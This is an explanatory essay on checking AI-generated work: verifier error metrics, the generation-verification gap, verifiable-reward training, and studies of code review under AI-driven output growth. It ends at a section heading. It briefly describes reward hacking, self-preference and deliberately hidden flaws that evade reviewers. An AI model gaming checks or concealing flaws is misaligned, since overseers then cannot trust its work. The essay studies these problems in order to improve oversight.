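# Verification as the bottleneck in AI-assisted work, and whether AI can learn to check itself

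## What generating and checking are, and how the difference is measured

In AI-assisted work, verification means judging whether the work is correct, such as whether a program does what its user asked, a proof holds, or the figures in a report are true. AI systems now produce code, proofs and reports faster than people can check them, which has made checking a research subject of its own. Some researchers and practitioners conclude that human checking limits what AI can deliver. Others hold that developers can train AI to judge work better than people do, and still others expect trained checking to fail where people need it most. The disagreement depends a good deal on how people define and measure checking.

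A generator produces the work, and a verifier judges it. The generator is usually a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text to write text and code. The verifier can be a person, a program or another model. If one friend fills in a Sudoku grid and another checks the rows, columns and boxes for repeated digits, the first is the generator and the second is the verifier. In software, a model might write a function that removes duplicate entries from a customer list and submit it as a pull request, a proposed change that somebody reviews before it joins the main project. Its verifiers might include a colleague who reads the change, a suite of tests that runs it, or a second model that comments on it.

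Some verifiers return only a verdict, while others also identify what is wrong. In a verification-refinement loop, the generator revises its work in response to the verifier's feedback, and this repeats until the verifier accepts the work or the rounds run out. Verifiers can report faults that do not exist, so some systems add meta-verification, which checks whether the reported faults are real and justify the verdict.

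Self-verification is a model judging its own output. The model can do this in a separate call, where it is asked to judge its finished answer, or within the answer as it writes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched the outputs of 21 models for phrases such as "let me check". They found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% of those from DeepSeek, against 1–2% for the Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. Such phrases are weak evidence that a real check took place. Still, a model that corrects its errors while writing leaves fewer for a separate call to find, so testing only the separate call can understate how much the model checks. Self-verification is also prone to self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output above equal or better work by others.

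### What a verifier can rest on

Checking is simplest when the verifier can compare the output with a reference solution, which is a known correct answer or worked solution. The comparison can still go wrong, because the same number can be written in different ways, such as 1/2 and 0.5. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

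Programmers check code by running it, because there is rarely a single correct version to compare it with. A test feeds the program an input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests cover only a sample of a program's behaviour, so they miss any fault that none of them triggers. When researchers expanded the number of tests eighty-fold for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, models' measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%.

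A formal proof checker is much more reliable. In Lean, the most prominent of these systems, a mathematician or a model writes both the statement and its proof in a programming language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains that the kernel certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches the intended problem. In November 2026, a critic of the Lean archive of the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis objected that the kernel had checked only how the proof was assembled. An audit of the archive, *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), replies that for a formal proof, correct assembly and a valid argument are the same thing, even if the intermediate definitions look odd. Errors are still possible because the statement may not be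 the intended one, somebody may have bypassed the kernel (by adding an axiom, for instance), or the checking software may have a defect.

Much work has no answer key, test or formal statement to check it against, so the verifier must rely on judgement, as a teacher does when marking an essay. A model's judgement can let through many more wrong answers than a rule does, even on questions with definite answers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker passed no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, whereas a language model passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A specialised mathematics model in the same survey erred towards rejection instead, passing only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

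Developers also use reference solutions, tests and proof checkers to train models. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earned a reward, and in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) an automatic check decides the reward. The training program gives the model a problem, samples a group of answers, and gives each answer one point if it passes the check and zero if it fails. A common method then compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25, so a passing answer scores 0.75 above it and a failing answer 0.25 below. After rescaling these differences, the program makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

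*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a Chinese model that popularised the approach. The model had to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, where a simple rule could check it, and a compiler ran its code against preset test cases. The developers did not use learned judges to reward reasoning tasks. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents AlphaProof, a system that learns from a proof checker instead. Developers often report the results of such training as pass@1, the share of problems solved by a single attempt, averaged over attempts. The method rewards whatever the check accepts, even when the check is wrong, so it can also produce reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the check used in training without doing the task well.

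### Counting a verifier's errors

A verifier errs when it passes a faulty output (a false acceptance) or rejects a sound one (a false alarm). Its catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that it rejects. Technical papers often call a false acceptance a "false positive" and a false alarm a "false negative", because "positive" there means "judged correct".

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, blends the two kinds of error in proportions that have nothing to do with the verifier. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) gives the formula. If a share s of the outputs is sound, then

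accuracy = s × (share of sound outputs accepted) + (1 − s) × (catch rate).

When s is close to 1, the catch rate hardly counts. Suppose a generator produces 100 outputs, of which 90 are sound, and compare a verifier that accepts everything with one that does some work:

| | Accepts everything | Makes real distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs rejected (of 10) | 0 | 8 |
| Sound outputs rejected (of 90) | 0 | 9 |
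| Accuracy | 90% | 89% |
| Sound share of accepted outputs | 90% | 97.6% |

When most solutions are correct, a checker that approves everything can score higher on accuracy than one that catches errors. *CLUE* (2025) tested a language model as judge of solutions to AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest, written by a small model called Polaris-4B. The judge caught only 34.4% of the wrong solutions. Its overall accuracy suffered less than that figure suggests, because a capable generator produces few wrong solutions to misjudge.

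One remedy is to subtract the score a verifier could get without examining the outputs. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) subtracts the accuracy of always guessing the more common verdict, so when one candidate in ten is wrong, a verifier earns credit only for accuracy above 90%. *VerifierBench* (2026) adds the percentage of sound outputs accepted to the percentage of faulty outputs rejected, then subtracts 100. A verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. This score equals the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, so the two verifiers in the table score 0 and 70.

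Gupta and Joshi show that this difference also matters in training. When a verifier's errors are random, the strength of the learning signal in RLVR is proportional to the difference. If it is zero, the model has nothing to learn from, and if it is negative, training pushes the model toward wrong answers. The result does not cover errors that a model can learn to trigger, and for those a low error rate is much less reassuring.

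### The generation-verification gap

Error rates describe a verifier. Somebody who pairs it with a generator will want to know how much better the accepted work is than the work as it arrived. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, call this improvement the generation-verification gap and define it, for a generator f and a verifier g, as

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

Here J(f) is the expected quality of the generator's outputs, which is its accuracy when each answer is either right or wrong. The verifier gives every output a score, û_g, and the function w turns the score into a weight. In the simplest case, an accepted output gets weight 1 and a rejected output gets 0, so f[w(û_g)] is the generator with its rejected outputs filtered out.

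In the paper's example, the task is to work out how much Weng earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. The generator gives five answers. Three are correct, at $10. One treats 50 minutes as half an hour and gets $6, and another makes the same mistake, adds a $2 bonus that isn't in the problem, and gets $8. The verifier accepts two of the correct answers and the $8 answer, and rejects the $6 answer and the other correct one. Before filtering, 60% of the answers were right. After filtering, two of the three remaining answers are right, or 66.7%, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points. The verifier judged three of the five answers correctly, so its own accuracy is 60%. Accepting all five would have given the same accuracy but no gap.

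Absolute gaps are hard to compare across generators. A generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, and its few remaining errors are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible. In the example, that is 6.7/40, or about 17%. For a set of problems, they calculate this ratio for each problem and average the results.

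The gap follows directly from the error rates. Let p be the generator's accuracy, c the catch rate and a the false-alarm rate. The share of accepted outputs that are sound is then

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − c)],

and the gap is this share minus p. It is positive exactly when c is greater than a, that is, when the verifier rejects faulty work more readily than sound work. Lu and colleagues use the same subtraction under the name "verifier gain". They tested it on 144 pairings of models, sampling answers until the verifier accepted one or ten attempts had gone by. The predicted gain tracked the measured improvement, and more closely with ten attempts than with three.

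The formula also shows that the gap depends on both the generator and the verifier. The verifier from the table, with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, produces a gap of 31.8 points when paired with a generator that is right half the time. The gap falls to 7.6 points with a generator that is right 90% of the time and to 0.8 with one that is right 99% of the time, even on the generous assumption that subtler errors are no harder to catch. The relative gap rises from 64% to 78% over the same range, although the verifier has not changed. Neither figure reflects how much good work the verifier rejects. A verifier that accepts only one answer in a hundred, and is always right about the ones it accepts, has the largest gap possible, but it is useful only if new answers take little time or money to produce.

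### Three kinds of gap

Researchers have used the term "gap" for quite different things. Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual, computational and aesthetic gaps. These differ in what the verifier is judging, how cleanly the outcome can be measured, and how far the ability can be traced to particular training data.

For facts, the gap between checking and generating is the difference between recognising an answer and recalling it. A model may answer "Is Paris the capital of France?" correctly more often than "What is the capital of France?", much as a person may pick a name from a list without being able to produce it. The first question has only two possible answers, while the second requires the model to choose from its whole vocabulary. Factual answers are clearly right or wrong, and experimenters can control which facts a model sees. Davidson and colleagues did this and found that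 models learn to verify new facts before they can state them. The measured gap depends on which wrong answers the model is asked to check, because "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

A computational gap arises where finding an answer takes a search and checking it does not. The P versus NP question is whether P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, differs from NP, the class whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report that most computer scientists believe they do, and the theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence at 96%. Davidson and colleagues therefore overstate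 what is known when they call generation "provably harder" for many such problems.

The advantage is easy to reproduce on a small scale. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes training a small language model on graphs (networks of points and lines) to tell whether a proposed route visits every point once and returns to the start. The model learned to recognise such routes without learning to produce them. The advantage can also reverse. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of finding two graphs that differ in structure. A triangle and a square are a correct answer that anyone can produce, but a verifier that has to handle any submitted pair may face two large, complicated graphs and must rule out every way of matching one to the other. When many answers are right, a generator needs only one,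 perhaps an easy one, while the verifier must also handle borderline cases.

Aesthetic gaps concern quality. Many readers can tell that Shakespeare is good but could not write like him, and language models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it. Because there is no answer key, researchers have to score the verifier against somebody's preferences. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) concludes that in such domains, selecting outputs with a verifier raises their expected quality but cannot guarantee that any one of them is correct.

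A finding about one kind of gap is poor evidence about another, because the verifier's advantage comes from a different source in each. Someone who cannot solve a Sudoku can still check a finished grid against the rules. A model that never learned a fact has no comparable procedure for checking it, and Lu and colleagues point out that on questions of specialised knowledge, verifying an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. Extra computing time may allow a longer search, but it will not supply a missing fact or settle a matter of taste. Ordinary work requires all of these kinds of checking. In the pull request for the customer list, a reviewer has to check whether the function returns the right entries, whether the software library it calls really has the option it uses, and whether the next programmer will be able to read it. Success on Sudoku is evidence about the first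 of these checks at most.

### Effort and reliability

"Checking is easier than doing" can mean that checking takes less effort, or that a given model does it more reliably. The textbook chapter *Oversight* mostly uses the first meaning. For example, comparing smartphones from reviews takes less work than designing one, and refereeing research takes less work than producing it. The chapter also gives exceptions. Certifying that software is secure can take more work than writing it, because the certifier has to rule out every hole, while an attacker needs only one.

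Reliability is how often a checker's verdicts are right, and it can vary separately from the effort of checking. A model can judge a long proof in seconds and be wrong, while a careful referee might need months. A model uses about as much computation to say whether Paris is the capital of France as to name the capital, but its yes-or-no answers may be more reliable. For a company with more pull requests than its reviewers can handle, the immediate problem is the staff effort that reviewing takes. Giving the reviews to a model eases that problem only if the model catches enough errors that staff can stop rereading the code it approves.

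*Hard2Verify* (2025) shows how easily the two meanings can be confused. The study had three models judge each step of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, using human annotators' judgments as the standard. Each model consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right when solving the problems, which the study took as a sign that verifying tends to be easier than generating. But the study measured reliability, and its comparison favors the verifier more than it appears to. Without reading a solution, a verifier could match the share of correct steps by approving every step, or exceed it by rejecting every step if most were wrong.

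## The view that human checking limits what AI can deliver, and the evidence from software

A company with overloaded code reviewers gains little when its developers write code faster. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the same problem throughout the economy if AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, come to do much of the work. They argue that the main limit on growth will then be people's capacity to check that work and take responsibility for it.

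Catalini and colleagues argue that the cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper and recorded knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and experience, and because some errors appear only after long use. An AI model may draft a hundred contracts in the time a lawyer needs to draft one, but the lawyer still takes about as long as before to read each one. They call the growing difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to check the "measurability gap". In their model, society's capacity for checking caps the value it gets from AI, however much the agents produce.

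This would explain why chatbots, image generators and tools for short pieces of code spread first, since users can judge their output in seconds. Longer tasks with higher stakes cost more to check, but competition pushes companies to automate them anyway. A company that deploys unchecked work keeps the savings, while other people bear part of the harm if the work fails. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect many companies to automate more work than they can check, so that measured output grows while hidden faults accumulate.

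The supply of capable checkers may shrink at the same time. A junior programmer learns to recognise bad code partly by writing routine code and getting it wrong. If AI does the routine work, fewer juniors will become the senior reviewers that companies need later, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the "Missing Junior Loop". They also argue that existing experts worsen the problem by recording their judgement in the data that trains their replacements, which they call the "Codifier's Curse".

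This argument is theoretical and rests mostly on the assumption that human time sets the cost of checking. The assumption fits a legal contract much better than a proof in Lean, where people need to examine only the statement being proved. Catalini and colleagues also don't regard the limit as permanent. They want companies and governments to expand checking capacity with better monitoring tools and training. They are much warier of having AI check AI, which they think would create false confidence because the systems share blind spots.

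### How checking time limits a speed-up

Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, seven to produce the work and three to check it. Even if AI produces the work instantly, the three hours of checking remain, so the job gets at most about 3.3 times faster (10/3). Most of that gain comes from the first improvements in speed. Producing the work ten times faster cuts the seven hours to 42 minutes, which already makes the whole job 2.7 times faster.

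Checking may also take longer than it did before. If it takes half as long again, the job needs 4.5 hours even with free generation, and the speed-up falls to 2.2. In general,

speed-up = 1 / [kv + (1 − v)/g],

where v is the share of the original time that went on checking, g is how many times faster generation has become, and k is how many times longer checking now takes. In the example, v is 0.3. If k reached 3.3, checking alone would fill the original ten hours and the gain would disappear.

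One reason to expect k to exceed 1 is that people checking a model's work have to reconstruct what was intended, which people who write something themselves already know. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Among those who compared their reviewing with the time before AI-assisted coding, 42% said they more often spent extra time making sense of poorly explained pull requests, and 25% said less often. Similarly, 49% said they more often met authors who could not explain or justify a change, and 26% said less often.

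The 3.3-fold figure assumes that people spend the seven hours they save on checking more jobs, so that somebody who used to finish one job in ten hours now checks 3.3 of them. If a team has separate reviewers who are already fully busy, it produces no more checked work until some of the writers start reviewing. But once generation takes no time, checking is the entire job, so faster checking speeds up the whole job by the same factor. Halving the three hours of checking would double the speed-up to 6.7.

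### When extra code cannot replace human effort

The hours example treats writing and checking as separate steps that every job needs in fixed amounts. Real production is a little more flexible. For instance, a team with plenty of code and few reviewers can try several versions and keep the one that is easiest to review. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines. Below one, they are complements in the sense that matters here, because increasing one without limit raises output only up to a ceiling. There is no such ceiling when the elasticity is one or higher.

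Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, give a formula for a single stage of software production. If the amount of code arriving at the stage grows by a factor A and the human effort there stays the same, output grows by the factor

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and θ is the weight on code, meaning the percentage by which output rises when code rises by 1%. Take an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights, so that θ is 0.5 and ρ is −3. As A grows, A^−3 shrinks to nothing, which leaves 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%. With the same equal weights, other elasticities give these increases in output:

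| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the code | Ten times the code | Unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 155% | 700% |
| 1.00 | 41% | 216% | No ceiling |

The elasticity makes a large difference only when code is very abundant. It makes little difference when the amount of code merely doubles, so a modest increase in coding is weak evidence about where the ceiling lies.

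A ceiling of 26% looks far stricter than a 3.3-fold speed-up, mainly because the formula holds human effort at the stage fixed, while in the hours example people move from writing to checking. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that real developers would also shift their effort, but say they left this out because the full problem has no tractable solution. The 26% is best understood as the ceiling before people shift their effort.

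### From lines of code to released software

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest platform for hosting software projects, to see how much of the gain from faster coding reaches finished software. They tracked the work through successive stages. Developers write lines of code in files, save related changes together as a "commit", submit commits to a project in a "pull request", and from time to time package the project as a "release" for users.

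The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, supervised agents edit files and run code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work on a task alone and then submit a pull request. The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who was similarly active exactly one year earlier, because many non-adopters from the same year might have been using AI privately. They then compared how each pair's weekly activity changed, relative to each developer's own average over the 11 weeks before adoption. The table gives the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Its last column shows what the formula above gives for autocomplete when applied stage by stage with the best-fitting values.

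| Weekly measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Formula for autocomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | Starting value |
| Files touched | 51% | 187% | 52% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 19% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 9% |

The study's total increases across the three generations are about 180% in commits, 50% in projects and 30% in releases. The releases figure excludes autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases themselves.

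Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity of 0.25 from the autocomplete results alone, because autocomplete affects only the writing of code. Their best fit gives the incoming work at each stage a weight of 0.75, instead of the equal weights in the earlier example. With these values, unlimited code raises the output of the next stage by up to 59%, but the effect shrinks at each stage, and releases rise by only about 9% after all five stages that follow coding.

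Supervised agents exceeded that ceiling. If they only wrote more lines, the same formula would predict 32% more commits and 9% more releases, but the study measured 109% and 20%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents' help at later stages, such as summarising changes for a reviewer. The 9% ceiling therefore applies to tools that only write code. It is higher for tools that take over more of the later work, and the researchers expect the gap between coding and shipping to narrow as tools do so.

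The estimates for commits are fairly convincing. People often adopt a new tool when they are about to get busy, which could make any tool look effective. To test for this, the researchers repeated the analysis for two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Commits rose 23% after people adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, far below the 109% rise for supervised agents.

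The evidence on releases is thinner because it comes only from the minority of developers in the sample who had published a release in the weeks before adoption. Among the supervised tools, releases rose by 29% after developers adopted Claude Code, while the estimated changes for GitHub's agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. These differences could come from the tools or from the people who chose them. The study also covers only public projects, and its agent users adopted the tools in 2025, so it does not capture the effect of more recent models.

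### Whether checking explains the shortfall

A gap between code and releases shows that something other than writing code limits output, but not that the limit is checking. Suppose the ten-hour job had consisted of five hours of writing, three of checking, and two of deciding what to build and fitting it into the product. Eliminating the writing time would make the job twice as fast. Eliminating the checking time as well would make it five times as fast, but the last two hours would prevent any further gain. Nobody could tell from total output alone how the five hours not spent writing were split between checking and other work.

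The formula has the same limitation. Its measure of human effort combines review, coordination and design decisions, so an elasticity of 0.25 describes how poorly code replaces all three together. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and the estimate suggestive.

Much of the decline in gains between lines of code and releases comes before anyone else normally reviews the work, which complicates the case for review as the bottleneck. With supervised agents, lines of code rose by 741%, but commits, which developers normally make before that review, rose by only 109%. In proportional terms, about 70% of the decline has happened by the commit stage. Developers may be checking and discarding some code as they go, and part of the decline may simply reflect wordy code, because agents tend to use more lines for the same job. Demirer and colleagues grant that this could inflate the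 counts of lines and files, but they point out that autocomplete shows a similar decline, even though the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion.

Releases are also an awkward measure of finished work. A team that publishes monthly can put twice as many improvements into each release without publishing more often, and a developer can get far more done within one project without adding to the number of projects. The increases of 50% and 30% could therefore understate how much useful software people produced, or overstate it if the extra releases contain little that anyone wants.

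Demand may also be a limit. Demirer and colleagues looked at new programs in several large app stores. Before coding agents became widespread, Apple's store added between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month, and in April 2026 it added about 100,000. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Total use did not rise in Google's store or the Chrome extension store either.

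Poor quality could explain this, and so could a lack of testing and polish, which would support the view that checking is the limit. It could also be that people have limited time for new apps and never find most of them. Demirer and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data. They add that use may follow later, as they had barely a year to observe apps made with agents. If the problem is demand, faster checking would only bring more unused apps to the store.

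Company data are open to similar competing explanations. Fiona Chen and James Stratton, doctoral students in economics at Harvard, studied 100,000 engineers at 500 companies using records from Jellyfish, a firm that analyses how engineering teams work. According to Jellyfish, in a preliminary version of their paper they found faster coding and no apparent loss of quality, but no significant increase in the number of features shipped and no shift toward more valuable work.

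Jellyfish suggests several reasons besides slow review. Gathering requirements, making design decisions and coordinating between teams may delay projects. Engineers may be spending the time they save on more thorough tests or on old problems in the code, neither of which counts as a new feature. Many companies also use AI for low-risk maintenance instead of the features customers are waiting for, and the effects may take longer to appear than the period the study covered. Only the delays in review and testing directly support the view that checking is the limit. If engineers are testing more thoroughly, they have chosen to spend some of the saved time on checking, which is different from being unable to check fast enough.

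Some practitioners doubt that writing code was ever the main constraint. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly lists product decisions, design reviews, quality assurance, compliance, infrastructure and release processes as the real bottlenecks, where faster coding adds to the backlog. About half of these, including design reviews, quality assurance and compliance, are forms of checking. The same article reports a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic. Fung said that writing code, writing tests and restructuring code rarely slow the team down any more, and that the bottlenecks are now verification, code review and security. Checking may well be the first limit for a team that builds coding agents, uses them heavily and has plenty of ideas to try, but a bank that needs six months to agree on a new feature may gain little from faster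 coding.

### What happened to review when output doubled

Records of the review process provide a more direct test. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. Engineers had unlimited use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers the company's 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the monthly average per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3. The typical pull request also got larger, which suggests that engineers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

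The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Keeping the same level of human review would have doubled each reviewer's work. Instead, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without any comment stayed at about half of all pull requests, so their number rose with the total.

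Together with the growth in volume, these shares imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by a factor of about 1.7, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month. Human attention thus limited how much careful review the company got, but it did not stop the company from merging far more code. Catalini and colleagues expect companies under pressure to let unchecked work through, and this result is much closer to that prediction than to a simple ceiling on output.

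Their theory also predicts that hidden faults will accumulate, but the evidence for this is less favourable. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change declined slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written pull request, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same project. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as evidence that quality held up in every respect, because their measures miss service failures, defects that surface later, and code that becomes hard to maintain. Engineers can undo a faulty change only after somebody notices the fault, which may take longer when fewer people read the code.

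Slow review may still have held output below what it could have been. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than comparable ones to merge after their first human review, though they went through no more rounds of revision. Late in the study, the company began letting AI review approve some changes automatically, which shortened the wait for many of them. At about that time, in early 2026, output rose sharply for all developers at once, as it should have if the wait had been limiting it. But stronger coding models had also just arrived, and He and colleagues cannot separate the two effects. They estimate that individual developers' use of AI accounts for roughly a 1.5-fold gain, and that the total effect of AI lies between that and the full 2.09.

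The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with many new projects and no limits on spending. Developers' gains averaged 44% in projects begun since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the 12% was not statistically distinguishable from zero. At an established company with mostly old code, writing code might still be a bottleneck, and there might be less extra code to check.

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews had become harder for 56% of those who could compare, and easier for 22%. Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted had become more frequent for 47% and less frequent for 19%. One developer said of colleagues in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Some of this pressure comes from authors who no longer read their own code closely before submitting it. Asked what helped, developers favoured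 having authors and automated tools do more of the checking before submission, and getting more support for review from their organisation. How much human checking limits a company therefore depends partly on how the company divides up the work, as well as on how fast people can read.

Developers who had used AI to review code reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with reviews than those who had not, although 78% of users thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. Most likely, people with too many reviews turn to AI for help, in which case the comparison is weak evidence of whether the help works. The sample may also be biased, since only about 9% of the developers who received the survey gave usable answers, and those with strong feelings about review may have been more likely to respond.

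The survey also bears indirectly on the claim that expertise will erode. Among reviewers, 62% agreed that their exchanges with authors now feel less like chances to mentor, and 19% disagreed. Half agreed that review has become less valuable for learning new ways to write code, and 28% disagreed. Reviewers were almost evenly split on whether it has become less valuable for keeping up an understanding of the company's code, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing. These answers fit the Missing Junior Loop, in which people stop learning from routine work. But they record how reviewers feel about their conversations, and the study did not test whether junior developers had become worse at finding faults. Any such decline would probably take years to show, because juniors who miss out on practice today would not be senior reviewers for some time.

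## The view that AI can be trained to check work better than people

If people cannot read everything that AI produces, AI could do more of the reading. Catalini and colleagues are wary of this, but other researchers think AI could become better at checking than people are. Their case has four steps. Checking work is usually easier than doing it. Developers can train AI on any task whose results they can check. Judging work is such a task, so they can train AI to do it. And AI can read far more than people can, without getting tired. No single author makes the whole case, and the earliest arguments were for the more modest claim that people could supervise AI.

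### Checking is usually easier than doing

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) argues from experience in research and development that verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that people could not verify an advanced AI's contributions to alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend.

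Asked for examples, Christiano said that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it, and that testing a graphics chip is much easier than building one. For software, he added the conditions that the checker should be able to use the program, get a clear explanation of it, and have its author write good tests. Many developers told Newman and colleagues that reviewers don't always get such an explanation.

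In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argues that judging whether a paper belongs at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, is easier than writing one that does. Writing a NeurIPS paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers might spend a total of 12 hours on it. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees that agree can both be wrong. Leike leaves open whether the accepted papers advance knowledge.

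In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives an example closer to everyday work. People who search a large program for bugs will miss many of them. If a model tells them which input makes the program fail and which line is responsible, they only have to check that line. In an OpenAI experiment, people found 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a model's criticisms to help them, even though summaries are not especially hard to judge.

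Confirming reported bugs removes false alarms but doesn't reveal bugs that the model never reports. Leike hopes to make progress in levels, with people first training an assistant on tasks they can judge unaided, then using its help to judge harder tasks and train a stronger assistant, and so on. Each level depends on trusting the assistant from the level below, and Leike calls knowing when to trust it a core open problem.

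Leike also gives exceptions to the general rule. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Deliberately hidden flaws may be much harder to find than honest mistakes. A reviewer cannot safely run code that might be malicious, and rewriting it could be easier than finding the hidden flaw. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth attributes much of his disagreement with Christiano to their different views on how easy verification is.

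### From checking to training

Jason Wei, who helped create OpenAI's reasoning model o1, proposes a "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). It holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

Wei lists five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the real quality of the solution, and solutions are easy to rank from better to worse. These conditions suit reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every attempt. Scoring a million attempts at one second each takes about 17 minutes on 1,000 machines. A person spending ten minutes on each would need more than 80 working years. Most AI benchmarks do not rank solutions, because they only mark answers right or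 wrong, but Wei points out that averaging over many problems still gives a graded score.

Developers can also make a task easier to check by doing work in advance. Reading a program for errors is tedious, but once somebody has written a thorough set of tests, a computer can quickly check any number of attempts. An answer key does the same for competition mathematics. People still have to do some work, but only once per problem instead of once per attempt. However, somebody must already know the answer, so a model trained this way is useful for new problems only if its skill carries over to them.

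For some problems, a computer can score proposed answers without knowing the best one in advance. Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one. A computer can measure any proposed arrangement and compare it with the others. Google's AlphaEvolve works on such problems by proposing solutions, scoring them and improving on the best.

Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of these are easy to verify. But Wei also notes that benchmarks that are hard to verify rarely become popular. The record therefore shows that AI does well on checkable tasks, but gives little evidence of how much worse it does on the rest. Wei accepts that some work is slower to check than to produce. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet that anyone can propose in a sentence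 would take years to test.

How easy a task is to verify depends on how much of the result needs checking. One of Wei's examples of easy checking is a site like Instagram. Any user can quickly see whether the site works, but not whether it stores passwords safely. An AI trained on users' verdicts would therefore learn to build sites that appear to work, whether or not they are secure.

### Training the checker

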